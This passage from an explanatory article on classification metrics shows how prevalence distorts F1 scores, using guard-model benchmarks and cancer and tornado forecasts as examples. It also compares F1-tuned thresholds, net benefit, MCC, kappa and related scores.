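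ARBITER's F1 was 20 points lower on ToxicChat than on WildGuardMix, even though both of its error rates were lower on ToxicChat. It missed 12.15% of the harmful prompts there, compared with 13.66% on WildGuardMix, and wrongly flagged 5.19% of the harmless ones, compared with 6.18%. The drop in F1 could therefore be mistaken for a failure to generalise to an unfamiliar dataset.

The difference must come from prevalence, and rearranging the formula gives the prevalence of each test set:

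(1 − *p*)/*p* = (2*R*/F1 − 1 − *R*) / *f*

For WildGuardMix, the right-hand side is (2 × 0.8634/0.8887 − 1.8634)/0.0618, or 1.29 harmless prompts for each harmful one, so about 44% of the prompts are harmful. For ToxicChat, it is 13.0, so about 7% are harmful. The last two columns of the next table show what F1 would have been at a common prevalence with the same error rates.

| Test set | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Implied prevalence | F1 | F1 at ToxicChat's prevalence | F1 at 50% |
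|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WildGuardMix** | 13.66% | 6.18% | 44% | 0.889 | 0.647 | 0.897 |
| **ToxicChat** | 12.15% | 5.19% | 7% | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| **AEGIS2.0** | 7.84% | 38.45% | 54% | 0.819 | 0.266 | 0.799 |

ARBITER has a lower F1 on ToxicChat than on WildGuardMix only because ToxicChat has a smaller share of positives. If the share were the same in both, ARBITER would score higher on ToxicChat. The result for AEGIS2.0 is more worrying, because ARBITER flagged 38% of the harmless prompts there, over seven times the rate on ToxicChat, yet its F1 was 13 points higher than on ToxicChat. A program that flagged every prompt in AEGIS2.0 would have an F1 of about 0.70.

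The effect remains when the model is trained on ToxicChat. Islam and colleagues also trained a version of ARBITER on that dataset, and on the test portion it missed 9.67% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 2.27% of the harmless ones. Both error rates are well below those of the version trained and tested on WildGuardMix, but the F1 is lower, at 0.822.

The two prevalences differ because the datasets were built for different purposes. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) deliberately mixed harmful and harmless prompts in WildGuardMix to cover many kinds of risk, and drew the test set from the synthetic part of that dataset. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a random sample of what people had typed into a chatbot's public demo, to match the real share of toxic prompts. It reports that 7.10% of the sample was toxic, which agrees with the prevalence calculated from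 ARBITER's scores.

The error rates show that the fall in F1 is not evidence that ARBITER fails to generalise. They don't prove that it judges real users' prompts better than synthetic ones, because Rao and colleagues included harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, and these look-alikes are harder to recognise as harmless than ordinary questions.

An F1 score is easier to judge next to the score of a program that flags everything. Islam and colleagues compare two guard models, ARBITER and AprielGuard, on WildJailbreak, a test of prompts that try to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. The models' F1 scores are close, at 0.976 for ARBITER and 0.96 for AprielGuard, but ARBITER flagged 7.6% of the harmless prompts and AprielGuard flagged 31%. Readers can see this difference only because Islam and colleagues also report false-positive rates. ARBITER's figures imply that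 about 90% of the prompts are harmful, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.95, only 0.01 below AprielGuard.

A classifier's F1 can also fall below the baseline of flagging everything. When Lin and colleagues tested HateBERT, a detector of abusive language, on ToxicChat, it flagged 77.3% of the toxic prompts, but its precision was only 6.3% and its F1 was 0.116. At least 7% of the prompts were toxic, so flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of at least 0.13.

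### Which comparisons are valid

F1 scores from different classifiers are comparable if they come from the same test set, because the prevalence and the cases are then the same. Most of Islam and colleagues' comparisons are of this kind. It is not valid to treat a difference between one classifier's scores on two test sets as a change in performance. This applies to fraud detection in two months with different amounts of fraud, a medical test in two hospitals with different shares of sick patients, and a test set before and after a researcher removes some of its negatives to balance the classes. Removing negatives raises F1 without any change to the classifier.

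Even on a single test set, F1 only shows which classifier is better at that set's prevalence. Classifiers A, B and C from the previous section all had an F1 of 0.769 on a test set with 30% positives. If the prevalence changes but their recall and false-positive rates stay the same, their F1 scores will differ.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 at 5% | F1 at 30% | F1 at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
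| **A** | 0.833 | 0.143 | 0.366 | 0.769 | 0.864 |
| **B** | 0.650 | 0.017 | 0.658 | 0.769 | 0.782 |
| **C** | 0.933 | 0.211 | 0.314 | 0.769 | 0.900 |

B is far ahead when positives are rare, and C is ahead when they are common. At a very low prevalence, the false-alarm term in the formula is much larger than the others, so F1 ranks classifiers by *R*/*f*, as precision does. At a very high prevalence, that term is close to zero, and F1 ranks them by recall. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) looks for the best compromise between the precision and recall rankings of all possible classifiers that do at least as well as chance. F1 provides that compromise only when about 32.5% of cases are positive.

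In a simulation by Li, the ranking of models by F1 shifted as prevalence changed. Li dropped and duplicated records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to create 156 datasets in which between 8% and 83% of people reoffended, and trained five standard models on each. F1 rose with prevalence for every model, and also for random guessing. The models' ranks by F1 varied more across datasets than their ranks by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. For logistic regression, the variance in rank was 2.2 with F1 and 0.6 with balanced accuracy. Some of these changes came from the models themselves, because Li retrained them on each dataset and tested them at a fixed threshold, and their recall fell almost to zero when few people reoffended. Stable rankings are also not enough to recommend a measure, since accuracy, which fails on rare events, ranked all five models more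 consistently than balanced accuracy did.

One remedy is to calculate F1 as if every test set had the same prevalence. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes this for comparing results from different datasets or periods. The researcher chooses a reference prevalence π₀ and multiplies the number of false positives by *p*(1 − π₀)/(π₀(1 − *p*)) before calculating precision and F1. The last two columns of the ARBITER table contain scores calibrated this way. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a study of methods for controlling language models, uses the same measure and shows that the actual prevalence cancels out of it.

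Calibration makes scores comparable only if the test sets differ in nothing but prevalence. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) states this assumption when it discusses measures that do not change with prevalence, but the assumption fails if one test set has harder prompts or sicker patients. Calibration also requires choosing a reference prevalence, π₀, and this choice can change which classifier scores best. Of the three classifiers above, B is the best at a π₀ of 5% and the worst at 60%.

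### When users care about precision

A good argument for using F1 over a measure that ignores prevalence is that people who read a classifier's alerts want to know how many of them are real, which depends on prevalence. On WildGuardMix, 92% of the prompts that ARBITER flagged were harmful, but on ToxicChat only 56% were. A moderator of a chatbot with traffic like ToxicChat's would spend almost half their time on harmless prompts. The false-positive rate of 5% makes this easy to overlook, but the lower F1 reflects it.

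An F1 score from a test set is a fair guide to performance in the user's own setting if the two have the same prevalence, and many test sets do not match in this way. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), which tests systems that look for damage in drone photographs of power lines, attributes the 37.9% prevalence in its benchmark to how the benchmark was built. Reported defect rates on real lines are 10 to 100 times lower. A classifier with a recall of 0.88 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 would have an F1 of 0.90 at the benchmark's prevalence, 0.56 at a tenth of it and 0.12 at a hundredth. An inspector who cares about precision on real lines would learn little from the 0.90.

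The inspector also cannot use the F1 score to work out precision at a different prevalence, even knowing the prevalence of the test set. Precision at any prevalence can be calculated from recall and the false-positive rate, as long as both rates hold there. A, B and C have the same F1 at 30% positives, but at 5% their precision is 23%, 67% and 19%. A user who cares about precision should therefore ask for precision at a stated prevalence, along with recall.

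Some classifiers are used on datasets with very different shares of positives. For example, developers often use a language model as a judge to count how often other models do something, such as giving harmful advice. They choose the judge by testing it on outputs that people have labelled, then apply it to models that may show the behaviour much more or much less often. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) warns that a judge can score a high F1 while doing badly on negatives, although counting how often something happens requires good performance on both classes. Suppose a developer tests B and C as judges on labelled outputs with 60% positives. C has an F1 of 0.900 and B has an F1 of 0.782. If the developer then uses C on a model that gives harmful advice 5% of the time, C will flag 25% of that model's outputs, while B would have flagged 4.9%.

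## Thresholds tuned for F1 and the costs they imply

The comparisons so far took each classifier's threshold as given. Developers often choose it by trying many thresholds and keeping the one with the highest F1. This choice sets how many extra false alarms they accept for one more hit. When they maximize F1, that number depends on how good the classifier is, not on how much harm each error does.

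### Half of the best F1

The rule for the best threshold is simplest when the scores are calibrated probabilities, which means they match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the cases with a score of 0.3 are positive. (In the previous section, "calibrated F1" meant F1 adjusted for prevalence.) Calibration does not require skill. A forecaster who gave every district a 1.8% chance of a tornado on every occasion would have been calibrated over Finley's three months, but the forecasts would not have distinguished dangerous days from quiet ones.

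F1 is 2TP divided by the number of flagged cases plus the number of positives. Suppose one more case is flagged, and it is positive with probability *s*. This adds 2*s* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, since the number of positives stays the same. A fraction rises if the ratio of the two additions is larger than the fraction, so flagging the case raises F1 if 2*s* > F1, or *s* > F1/2.

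The developer can therefore label cases positive in order of probability, starting with the most probable, and stop when the next probability is below half of the F1 reached so far. F1 is then at its maximum, and the threshold is half of that value. Lipton and colleagues proved this in 2014, and *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives it with calculus. The argument treats counts as equal to their averages, which is accurate for large test sets. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) shows that no rule can achieve a higher F1 than a single cut on the true probability.

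The next table applies the rule to 1,000 imaginary cases, 70 of them positive.

| Probability | Cases | Positives | F1 if the classifier flags this row and all rows above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 0.356 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 0.554 |
| 30% | 60 | 18 | **0.568** |
| 10% | 80 | 8 | 0.459 |
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 0.131 |

The best F1 is 0.568, and half of it is 0.284. The classifier should flag the cases at 30% but not those at 10%.

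Because F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold that maximizes it never exceeds 0.5. Tuning for F1 therefore cannot suit anyone who considers a false alarm worse than a miss, such as the owner of an email filter that deletes whatever it flags.

When thresholds are tuned for F1, a weaker classifier gets a lower one. Suppose another classifier can only sort the same 1,000 cases into 100 with a probability of 30%, 100 with 20% and 800 with 2.5%. Flagging the first two groups gives its best F1, 0.370, and its threshold is half that, 0.185. Maximizing F1 therefore means flagging a case with a 20% probability when using this classifier, but not when using the better one.

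The rule agrees with the earlier result that a classifier with no information should flag everything. If all 1,000 cases have a probability of 7%, flagging them all gives an F1 of 0.131. Half of that is about 6.5%, so every case is above the threshold.

Lipton and colleagues trained a model to label biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms and tuned a threshold for each term to maximize F1. For "Humans", the best F1 was 0.916 and the threshold was 0.458. For "Platypus", the model had almost no information, so the best F1 was 0.0005 and the threshold was 0.0002. With these thresholds, the model assigned each of several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles.

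The decision about one case also depends on the other cases. In an example by Lipton and colleagues, the classifier flags a case with a probability of 0.1 if it is the most probable in its batch. If all the others have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is 1/3, so the classifier does not flag the same case. This can make sense in document search, where a user may want to see a doubtful document if there is nothing better, but it makes little sense in medicine, where a patient's need for a biopsy does not depend on other patients.

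Tuning the threshold on a sample creates a further problem, which Lipton and colleagues call a winner's curse. Even an uninformative classifier's top-scoring case may happen to be positive. Flagging only that case can then give a higher F1 than flagging everything if the sample has fewer than about 1/*p*² cases, where *p* is the prevalence. For an event that occurs once in a thousand cases, that limit is a million cases.

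### The price of a false alarm

Any threshold on a calibrated probability implies a ratio between the harm of a false alarm and the benefit of a hit. Let *B* be the benefit and *C* the harm, each compared with leaving the same case unflagged. Flagging a case with probability *t* gains *tB* and loses (1 − *t*)*C* on average. The two are equal when *C*/*B* = *t*/(1 − *t*), so a person who flags cases at *t* and above is treating the harm of one false alarm as equal to the benefit of *t*/(1 − *t*) hits. At a threshold of 10%, that is one ninth of a hit, so the person accepts up to nine false alarms for one more hit.

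When a developer tunes the probability threshold *t* to maximize F1, the best *t* is half the resulting F1, and a false positive counts F1/(2 − F1) times as much as a false negative. This ratio is F∗, also known as Gilbert's ratio of verification.

| Best F1 | Threshold | Price of a false alarm, in hits | False alarms accepted for one more hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45% | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 35% | 0.54 | 1.9 |
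| 0.5 | 25% | 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.11 | 9 |
| 0.02 | 1% | 0.01 | 99 |

If Finley's F1 of 0.371 was the best he could do, his threshold was 18.5% and he accepted 4.4 false alarms for one more hit. The corresponding number of false alarms is about 4,300 for "Platypus" and 1.2 for "Humans". The platypus figure came only from how badly the model recognised such articles, and no librarian chose it as an acceptable number of wrong labels for finding one more.

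Correcting a miss and removing a false alarm change F1 by different amounts, even though F1 gives both errors the same weight in its denominator. Turning a miss into a hit raises the numerator, while removing a false alarm only lowers the denominator.

If the harms of each type of error are fixed, the threshold on a calibrated probability should be the same for every classifier. Tuning for F1 instead makes the threshold depend on the classifier's best F1. Suppose a hospital replaces a cancer test whose best F1 was 0.2 with one whose best F1 is 0.7. The threshold rises from 10% to 35%, so patients with a 20% risk no longer get a biopsy, although a missed cancer is as dangerous as before.

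The number of false alarms that tuning for F1 accepts for one more hit also changes with prevalence. This can be calculated from the full F1 formula and the score distributions in one simulation from *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (Nikolopoulos, 2025). As prevalence falls from 1% to 0.01%, the best cut on the original score rises from 0.62 to 0.78, but the probability that a case at the cut is positive falls from 30% to 12%. Tuning for F1 then means accepting 7.6 false alarms for one more hit, up from 2.3, even if each error does the same harm. Nikolopoulos argues that the best threshold for F1 goes to 1 as events become rarer, so that the classifier stops raising alarms, but the proof fails because its F1 formula leaves out the missed positives.

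Other combinations of precision and recall have the same flaw. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* proposes a score that is half the product of precision and recall, and the threshold that maximizes this score is half the precision. The same threshold maximizes the geometric mean of precision and recall, because the geometric mean is highest when their product is highest.

The choice of measure can also change the model itself if developers fit the model using that measure. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure*, found the straight line that best separated two simulated classes under each of three measures: accuracy, F1 and the MCC. The three lines lay at quite different angles, so the choice of measure affected how much each feature mattered as well as how many cases were flagged.

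### What choosing β can change

The same reasoning works for Fβ. Flagging one more case adds (1 + β²)*s* to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so the best threshold is Fβ/(1 + β²). Since Fβ is at most 1, this threshold can be no higher than 0.8 for β = 0.5, 0.2 for β = 2 and 0.1 for β = 3. A small β can therefore suit people who find false alarms worse than misses.

But the threshold still depends on how well the test performs. A doctor who wants to act at a 10% risk could use β = 2 only if the best F2 was 0.5. If a better test raised the best F2 to 0.8, the threshold would rise to 16%. To keep the threshold at 10%, the doctor would need a different β for each test, and the scores would no longer be comparable.

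Assel and Vickers (2025) use four imaginary cancer tests to show how much this matters in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*. They assume that 20% of patients have cancer and that doctors would do 10 to 20 biopsies to find one more cancer. The table gives biopsies and cancers per 10,000 patients.

| Test | Recall | Specificity | Biopsies | Cancers found | F1 | F2 | F3 |
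|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Specific** | 60% | 90% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| **Sensitive** | 90% | 60% | 5,000 | 1,800 | 0.514 | 0.692 | 0.783 |
| **Highly sensitive** | 95% | 50% | 5,900 | 1,900 | 0.481 | 0.683 | 0.795 |
| **Extremely sensitive** | 99% | 47% | 6,220 | 1,980 | 0.482 | 0.696 | 0.818 |

Each step down the table requires fewer than ten extra biopsies per extra cancer found (5, 9 and 4), so these doctors should prefer each test to the one above it. F1 ranks the first test far ahead of the others. F2 correctly ranks the last test highest but reverses the middle two, and F3 ranks all four correctly.

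F3 can favor the wrong test when prevalence changes. If 12.5% of patients have cancer, moving from the sensitive to the extremely sensitive test means 1,250 extra biopsies to find 113 extra cancers, or about 11 biopsies per cancer. A doctor who would accept at most 10 should now choose the sensitive test, but F3 is still higher for the extremely sensitive one. Assel and Vickers conclude that nobody can rationally fix β in advance. Their example uses four invented tests, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs, but it does show that a β that looks sensible can lead to the wrong choice.

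Few researchers seem to choose β at all. Assel and Vickers searched PubMed and found 13,531 records for "F1 score", 88 for "F2 score" and 2 for "F3 score".

### Proper measures

Statisticians call a measure proper if, on average, no set of probabilities scores better than the correct ones. It is strictly proper if only the correct probabilities get the best score, and semi-proper if some incorrect ones can score equally well. With an improper measure, a model can score better on average by giving incorrect probabilities.

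F1 is improper when the threshold comes from a medical or practical decision, meaning that a wrong model can score higher than the true risks. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, show this with 2,000 simulated datasets in which they knew every patient's true risk. At a threshold of 10%, the true risks had an average F1 of 0.500. A model that understated the risks, predicting just over half as many events as occurred, had an F1 of 0.559. It flagged fewer patients, which raised its F1 because the best threshold for F1 was far above 10%.

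Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should be proper, and it should either describe statistical performance alone or weigh errors by their actual costs. Seventeen measures met both criteria and 14 met one. Only F1 met neither, a finding that also appears in the published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025).

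Only F1 failed both criteria, but this is less damning than it sounds. All 11 measures they calculated from a confusion matrix at a fixed threshold, including accuracy and recall, failed the first. F1 failed the second because it ignores true negatives, which in their view mixes a judgement about usefulness into a statistical measure. But precision ignores true negatives too, and they passed it on that criterion. Failing the first criterion is more serious because it means a wrong model can score higher than the right one.

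Their real example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, often with a threshold of 10%. Van Calster and colleagues tested it on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. The model's probabilities were too low, and 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted. They corrected this by recalibrating the model, which changes the probabilities but keeps the patients in the same order.

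| At a threshold of 10% | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant tumours flagged | 414 | 427 |
| Benign tumours flagged | 164 | 269 |
| Accuracy | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.799 | 0.700 |
| MCC | 0.625 | 0.480 |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 |

The corrected probabilities were higher, so more women crossed the 10% threshold. The model flagged 13 more malignant tumours and 105 more benign ones, or about 8 false alarms for each extra malignant tumour. Up to 9 are acceptable at that threshold, so the change was a slight improvement. Most of the summary scores still fell sharply. At an F1 of 0.818, finding one more malignant tumour offsets only 1.4 false alarms.

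This case shows that F1 can fall by six points while the decisions stay about equally good. The improvement in decisions was too small to distinguish from chance, so there is no clear evidence that recalibration helped these women much. The fall in F1 also depends on keeping the threshold at 10%. Recalibration preserves the order of the patients, so a developer who can move the threshold could reach the same best F1 before and after.

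Van Calster and colleagues also state that F1 is semi-proper when the threshold equals the prevalence. This is true of Youden's J, but Lipton and colleagues showed that the best threshold for F1 equals the prevalence only if the best F1 is twice the prevalence. Van Calster's simulation happened to come close to meeting this condition, with a prevalence of 0.304 and an F1 at that threshold of 0.563, half of which is 0.28. F1 is also nearly flat in this region. A distorted model that in effect applied a threshold of 0.25 to the true risks also scored 0.563, so the error could not be seen in the simulation.

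In the ADNEX data, the two thresholds would coincide only if the best F1 were 0.97, which the model cannot reach. They can be far apart in other data. In the example based on Nikolopoulos's simulation, the prevalence was 1% and the best threshold was 30%.

### Net benefit

Net benefit uses the same price as before, but the user sets it first, by choosing *t*:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

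Here *n* is the number of cases. The formula counts hits and subtracts false alarms, weighting each false alarm by the number of hits that would offset it. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast irradiation, traces the formula to Peirce, who assigned a profit to each hit and a loss to each false alarm. Dividing Peirce's formula by the profit gives net benefit.

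A forecaster who never warns has a net benefit of zero. The next table compares Finley with a forecaster who always warns. Its values are net benefit multiplied by 2,803, so the unit is one correctly forecast tornado.

| Threshold *t* | False alarms accepted for one more hit | Finley | Always warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | 27.6 | 37.2 |
| 1% | 99 | 27.3 | 23.2 |
| 10% | 9 | 20.0 | −255 |
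| 20% | 4 | 10.0 | −637 |
| 28% | 2.6 | 0 | −1,019 |
| 50% | 1 | −44 | −2,701 |

At a threshold of 10%, Finley's forecasts were worth as much as 20 correct tornado forecasts with no false alarms. They were better than never warning only at thresholds below his precision of 28%. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows that using any classifier is better than flagging nobody if the event's frequency among flagged cases is above the threshold *t*, and better than flagging everybody if its frequency among unflagged cases is below *t*. Tornadoes occurred in 0.9% of the cases where Finley forecast none, so his forecasts were useful to anyone with a threshold between 0.9% and 28%. Köppen reported these two percentages in place of an overall score.

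The last row shows why Finley scored lower on accuracy than a forecaster who never warns. At a threshold of 50%, one false alarm cancels out one hit, as it did in that comparison. Accuracy is the right measure for someone who considers a false tornado alarm as bad as a missed tornado.

Net benefit can also show that a classifier is not worth using. Assel and Vickers describe a cancer with a prevalence of 0.1% and a test with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Among 10,000 patients, the test would find 8 cancers and flag 999 healthy people, a precision of 0.8%, or about 126 biopsies for each cancer found. A doctor who would do at most 20 biopsies to find one cancer should ignore the test. But F1 is zero if the doctor does no biopsies and above zero if the test finds even one cancer, so F1 would still favor using the test. In the Finley example, this same property was an advantage of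 F1 over accuracy.

True negatives affect net benefit only through *n*, which is the same for all classifiers on one test set. If Finley had split his districts to add tornado-free occasions without adding false alarms, his net benefit would have shrunk, but whether it beat never warning would not have changed. F1 and net benefit therefore differ mainly in how the weight of a false alarm relative to a hit is set, since the analyst chooses it for net benefit but not for F1. Van Calster and colleagues argue that net benefit does account for true negatives, because it measures the harm of a false alarm against leaving a healthy person alone.

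For a model that outputs probabilities, *t* sets both the weight of a false alarm relative to a miss and the classification threshold, so net benefit falls if the probabilities are badly wrong near *t*. Users of uncalibrated scores can instead calculate expected cost, a weighted sum of misses and false alarms that allows any threshold on the score. With a miss weighted nine times as heavily as a false alarm, the threshold with the lowest expected cost for ADNEX was 6% before recalibration and 15% after.

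### When nobody knows the costs

One objection to net benefit is that the costs are often unknown. According to the paper on breast irradiation, profit and loss are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if *t* isn't based on real harms and benefits.

One reply is that people can often name a threshold without putting a value on each outcome. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Assel and Vickers add that a doctor who cannot say at what risk they would act cannot use a predicted risk anyway.

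People will still disagree about the threshold *t*, so the usual practice is to show results for a range of values. A decision curve plots net benefit against *t*, next to the lines for flagging everybody and flagging nobody. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006, according to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. For ADNEX, clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds between 5% and 40%, and the model had a higher net benefit than flagging everybody or nobody throughout that range, so they could agree that it was useful without agreeing on a threshold.

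The range of thresholds has to be reasonable and, ideally, fixed in advance, or researchers could pick the part of the curve where their model looks best. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots thresholds from 5% to 95% but bases its interpretation on the 5% to 30% range, which was set beforehand. A missed cancer counts 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral at the 5% threshold and 2.3 times as much at 30%.

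A rough idea of the costs is sometimes enough to choose between classifiers with the same F1. Classifiers A, B and C from the earlier fraud example all had an F1 of 0.769. Their net benefits are equal only at a threshold of 38.5%, half of that F1. C is best at any lower threshold, and B is best at any higher one. The bank therefore does not need to know the exact cost of a missed fraud or an annoyed customer. It should choose C if it would block more than 1.6 honest payments to stop one more fraud, and B otherwise.

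## Single scores that count true negatives

Classifiers A, B and C have the same F1, although B blocks 12 honest payments and C blocks 148. For imbalanced data, researchers often recommend replacing F1 with one of several scores that use all four cells of the confusion matrix. These scores distinguish the three classifiers, but their rankings differ. Balanced accuracy ranks C first and B last, while the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), Cohen's kappa and P4 all rank B first.

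### The scores on Finley's table

| Score | Formula | Finley | No value when |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced accuracy** | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 0.761 | the test set lacks one class |
| **Youden's J** | recall − false-positive rate | 0.523 | the test set lacks one class |
| **MCC** | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)) | 0.377 | the test set or the predictions lack one class |
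| **Cohen's kappa** | (accuracy − *e*) / (1 − *e*) | 0.355 | all cases and all predictions are of the same class |
| **P4** | 4 × TP × TN / (4 × TP × TN + (TP+TN)(FP+FN)) | 0.538 | all answers are wrong, or all are right and one class is missing |

J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the two scores contain the same information. J is also Peirce's score from 1884, which he explained using an infallible source. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, instead use students who copy some of the answers in a yes/no exam and guess the rest. J equals the share of answers copied, however many of the correct answers are "yes". Balanced accuracy is also the accuracy the classifier would have if half of the cases were positive, as Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mind your prevalence!*.

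MCC is the correlation between predicted and true labels, and Doolittle's first score is its square. MCC is also the geometric mean of J and markedness, which is precision plus negative predictive value minus one. For Finley's forecasts, markedness is the difference between Köppen's two percentages, 28.0% and 0.9%. MCC is therefore high only if the forecasts depend strongly on the weather and the weather also differs strongly between the two kinds of forecast.

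Kappa corrects accuracy for agreement expected by chance. The *e* in its formula is the accuracy expected from someone who flags the same number of cases at random. A forecaster who placed 100 tornado warnings at random would have been right 94.7% of the time. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, so his kappa is 0.355, the fraction of the gap between 94.7% and 100% that he closed. Doolittle calculated this corrected accuracy and then rejected it. Psychologists use kappa to measure agreement between two raters, and meteorologists call it the Heidke skill score.

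Baygin and colleagues illustrate kappa's best-known peculiarity with two tables of 100 cases. Accuracy is 85% in both, but kappa is 0.700 in the first and 0.318 in the second, where 85 cases are positive. They attribute the lower value to higher chance agreement and warn against reading it as worse performance. But the second classifier recognises only 5 of the 15 negatives, so its low kappa partly reflects poor performance.

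P4 extends F1 to both classes. It is the harmonic mean of precision, recall, specificity and negative predictive value, so it is close to zero if any of the four is.

A forecaster who never warns scores 0.5 on balanced accuracy and zero on J, kappa and P4. For the same forecaster, the MCC formula gives 0/0. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman replace the empty cells with a tiny number and let it approach zero, which gives an MCC of zero. On a test set without positives, recall is undefined, so balanced accuracy and J are also undefined unless the researcher adds a rule, as Sebastiani did for his measure K.

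### How the scores behave when positives are rare

If prevalence changes while recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, balanced accuracy and J do not change, but the other three scores do. The next table uses the classifier from the earlier section on prevalence, which has a recall of 0.88 and a false-positive rate of 0.05.

| Prevalence | Precision | Balanced accuracy | MCC | Kappa | P4 | F1 |
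|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.994 | 0.915 | 0.619 | 0.569 | 0.750 | 0.933 |
| 50% | 0.946 | 0.915 | 0.832 | 0.830 | 0.915 | 0.912 |
| 10% | 0.662 | 0.915 | 0.733 | 0.724 | 0.848 | 0.755 |
| 1% | 0.151 | 0.915 | 0.352 | 0.245 | 0.408 | 0.258 |
| 0.1% | 0.017 | 0.915 | 0.119 | 0.032 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

With 90% positives, F1 is at its highest, while MCC and kappa are well below their values at 50%. With rare positives, all of them fall along with F1. Chicco and colleagues give a formula that explains the fall in MCC:

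MCC = J × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / (*b*(1 − *b*)))

Here *p* is the prevalence and *b* is the share of cases the classifier flags. When positives are very rare, most flagged cases are usually false alarms, so *b* is much larger than *p* and the square root is small.

MCC, kappa and P4 resemble F1 on rare events because these scores change less and less as true negatives accumulate. Baygin and colleagues held true positives at 90 and false positives and false negatives at 10 each. MCC was −0.100 with no true negatives, 0.809 with 100 and 0.899 with 10,000, while F1 stayed at 0.900. As true negatives increase without limit, MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall, kappa approaches F1, and P4 approaches 2F1/(1 + F1), which ranks classifiers exactly as F1 does. Finley's table is near these limits, with a kappa of 0.355 compared with an F1 of 0.371, and an MCC of 0.377 compared with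 a geometric mean of 0.392.

*The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) shows exactly how kappa compares with F1. On a fixed test set, kappa ranks classifiers by a ratio that gives each error a weight of one half, as F1 does. F1 gives a true positive a weight of 1 and a true negative a weight of 0. At prevalence *p*, kappa gives a true negative a weight of *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) and a true positive a weight of 1 minus that amount. At Finley's prevalence, a true negative has a weight of 0.0003.

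The scores also differ in how they weigh misses against false alarms. Starting from Finley's table, one more hit makes up for about 4.4 more false alarms under F1, 4.3 under kappa, 4.4 under P4 and 5.9 under MCC. Under J and balanced accuracy, it makes up for 54, the number of quiet occasions per tornado. For rare events, then, replacing F1 with kappa or P4 changes little, but replacing it with balanced accuracy makes a false alarm count about one-twelfth as much relative to a hit.

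### The dispute over MCC

The biochemist B. W. Matthews used the coefficient in 1975 to compare predicted and observed protein structures, and Baldi and colleagues proposed it for machine learning in 2000. Its most active advocates are Chicco and Jurman, who argue that researchers in every field should use it instead of accuracy and F1.

Their main argument is that MCC is high only if recall, specificity, precision and negative predictive value are all high. This follows from another way of writing it:

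MCC = √(product of the four rates) − √(product of one minus each rate)

The second root is never negative, and none of the four rates exceeds 1, so each rate is at least MCC². If MCC is 0.9, for example, all four rates are at least 0.81. No other score that Chicco and colleagues examined guarantees that all four are high. High balanced accuracy ensures that three are high, and high F1 ensures two.

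The guarantee is weak at the MCC values common for rare events. Finley's MCC of 0.377 guarantees only that each rate is at least 14%. A low MCC also does not show which rate is low.

Chicco and Jurman also made up six confusion matrices for weak classifiers and found that only MCC revealed the weakness in all six. But in the two matrices where F1 failed to reveal it, including use case A1, at least half of the examples were positive. In the two with about 10% positives, Chicco and Jurman consider the low F1 scores informative.

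They also compared classifiers on gene data from 62 people, 40 of whom had colon cancer. The method with the best F1, k-nearest neighbours, correctly classified 52% of the healthy people, while the method with the best MCC, gradient boosting, correctly classified 69%. This is a fair illustration of what F1 can miss, but each test set had only about 12 people, and the scores were averages over ten random splits. When Chicco and colleagues returned to the same data a year later, the average MCC of a decision tree was 0.447 instead of 0.53, a change about twice the gap between the first and last of the four methods in their new ranking.

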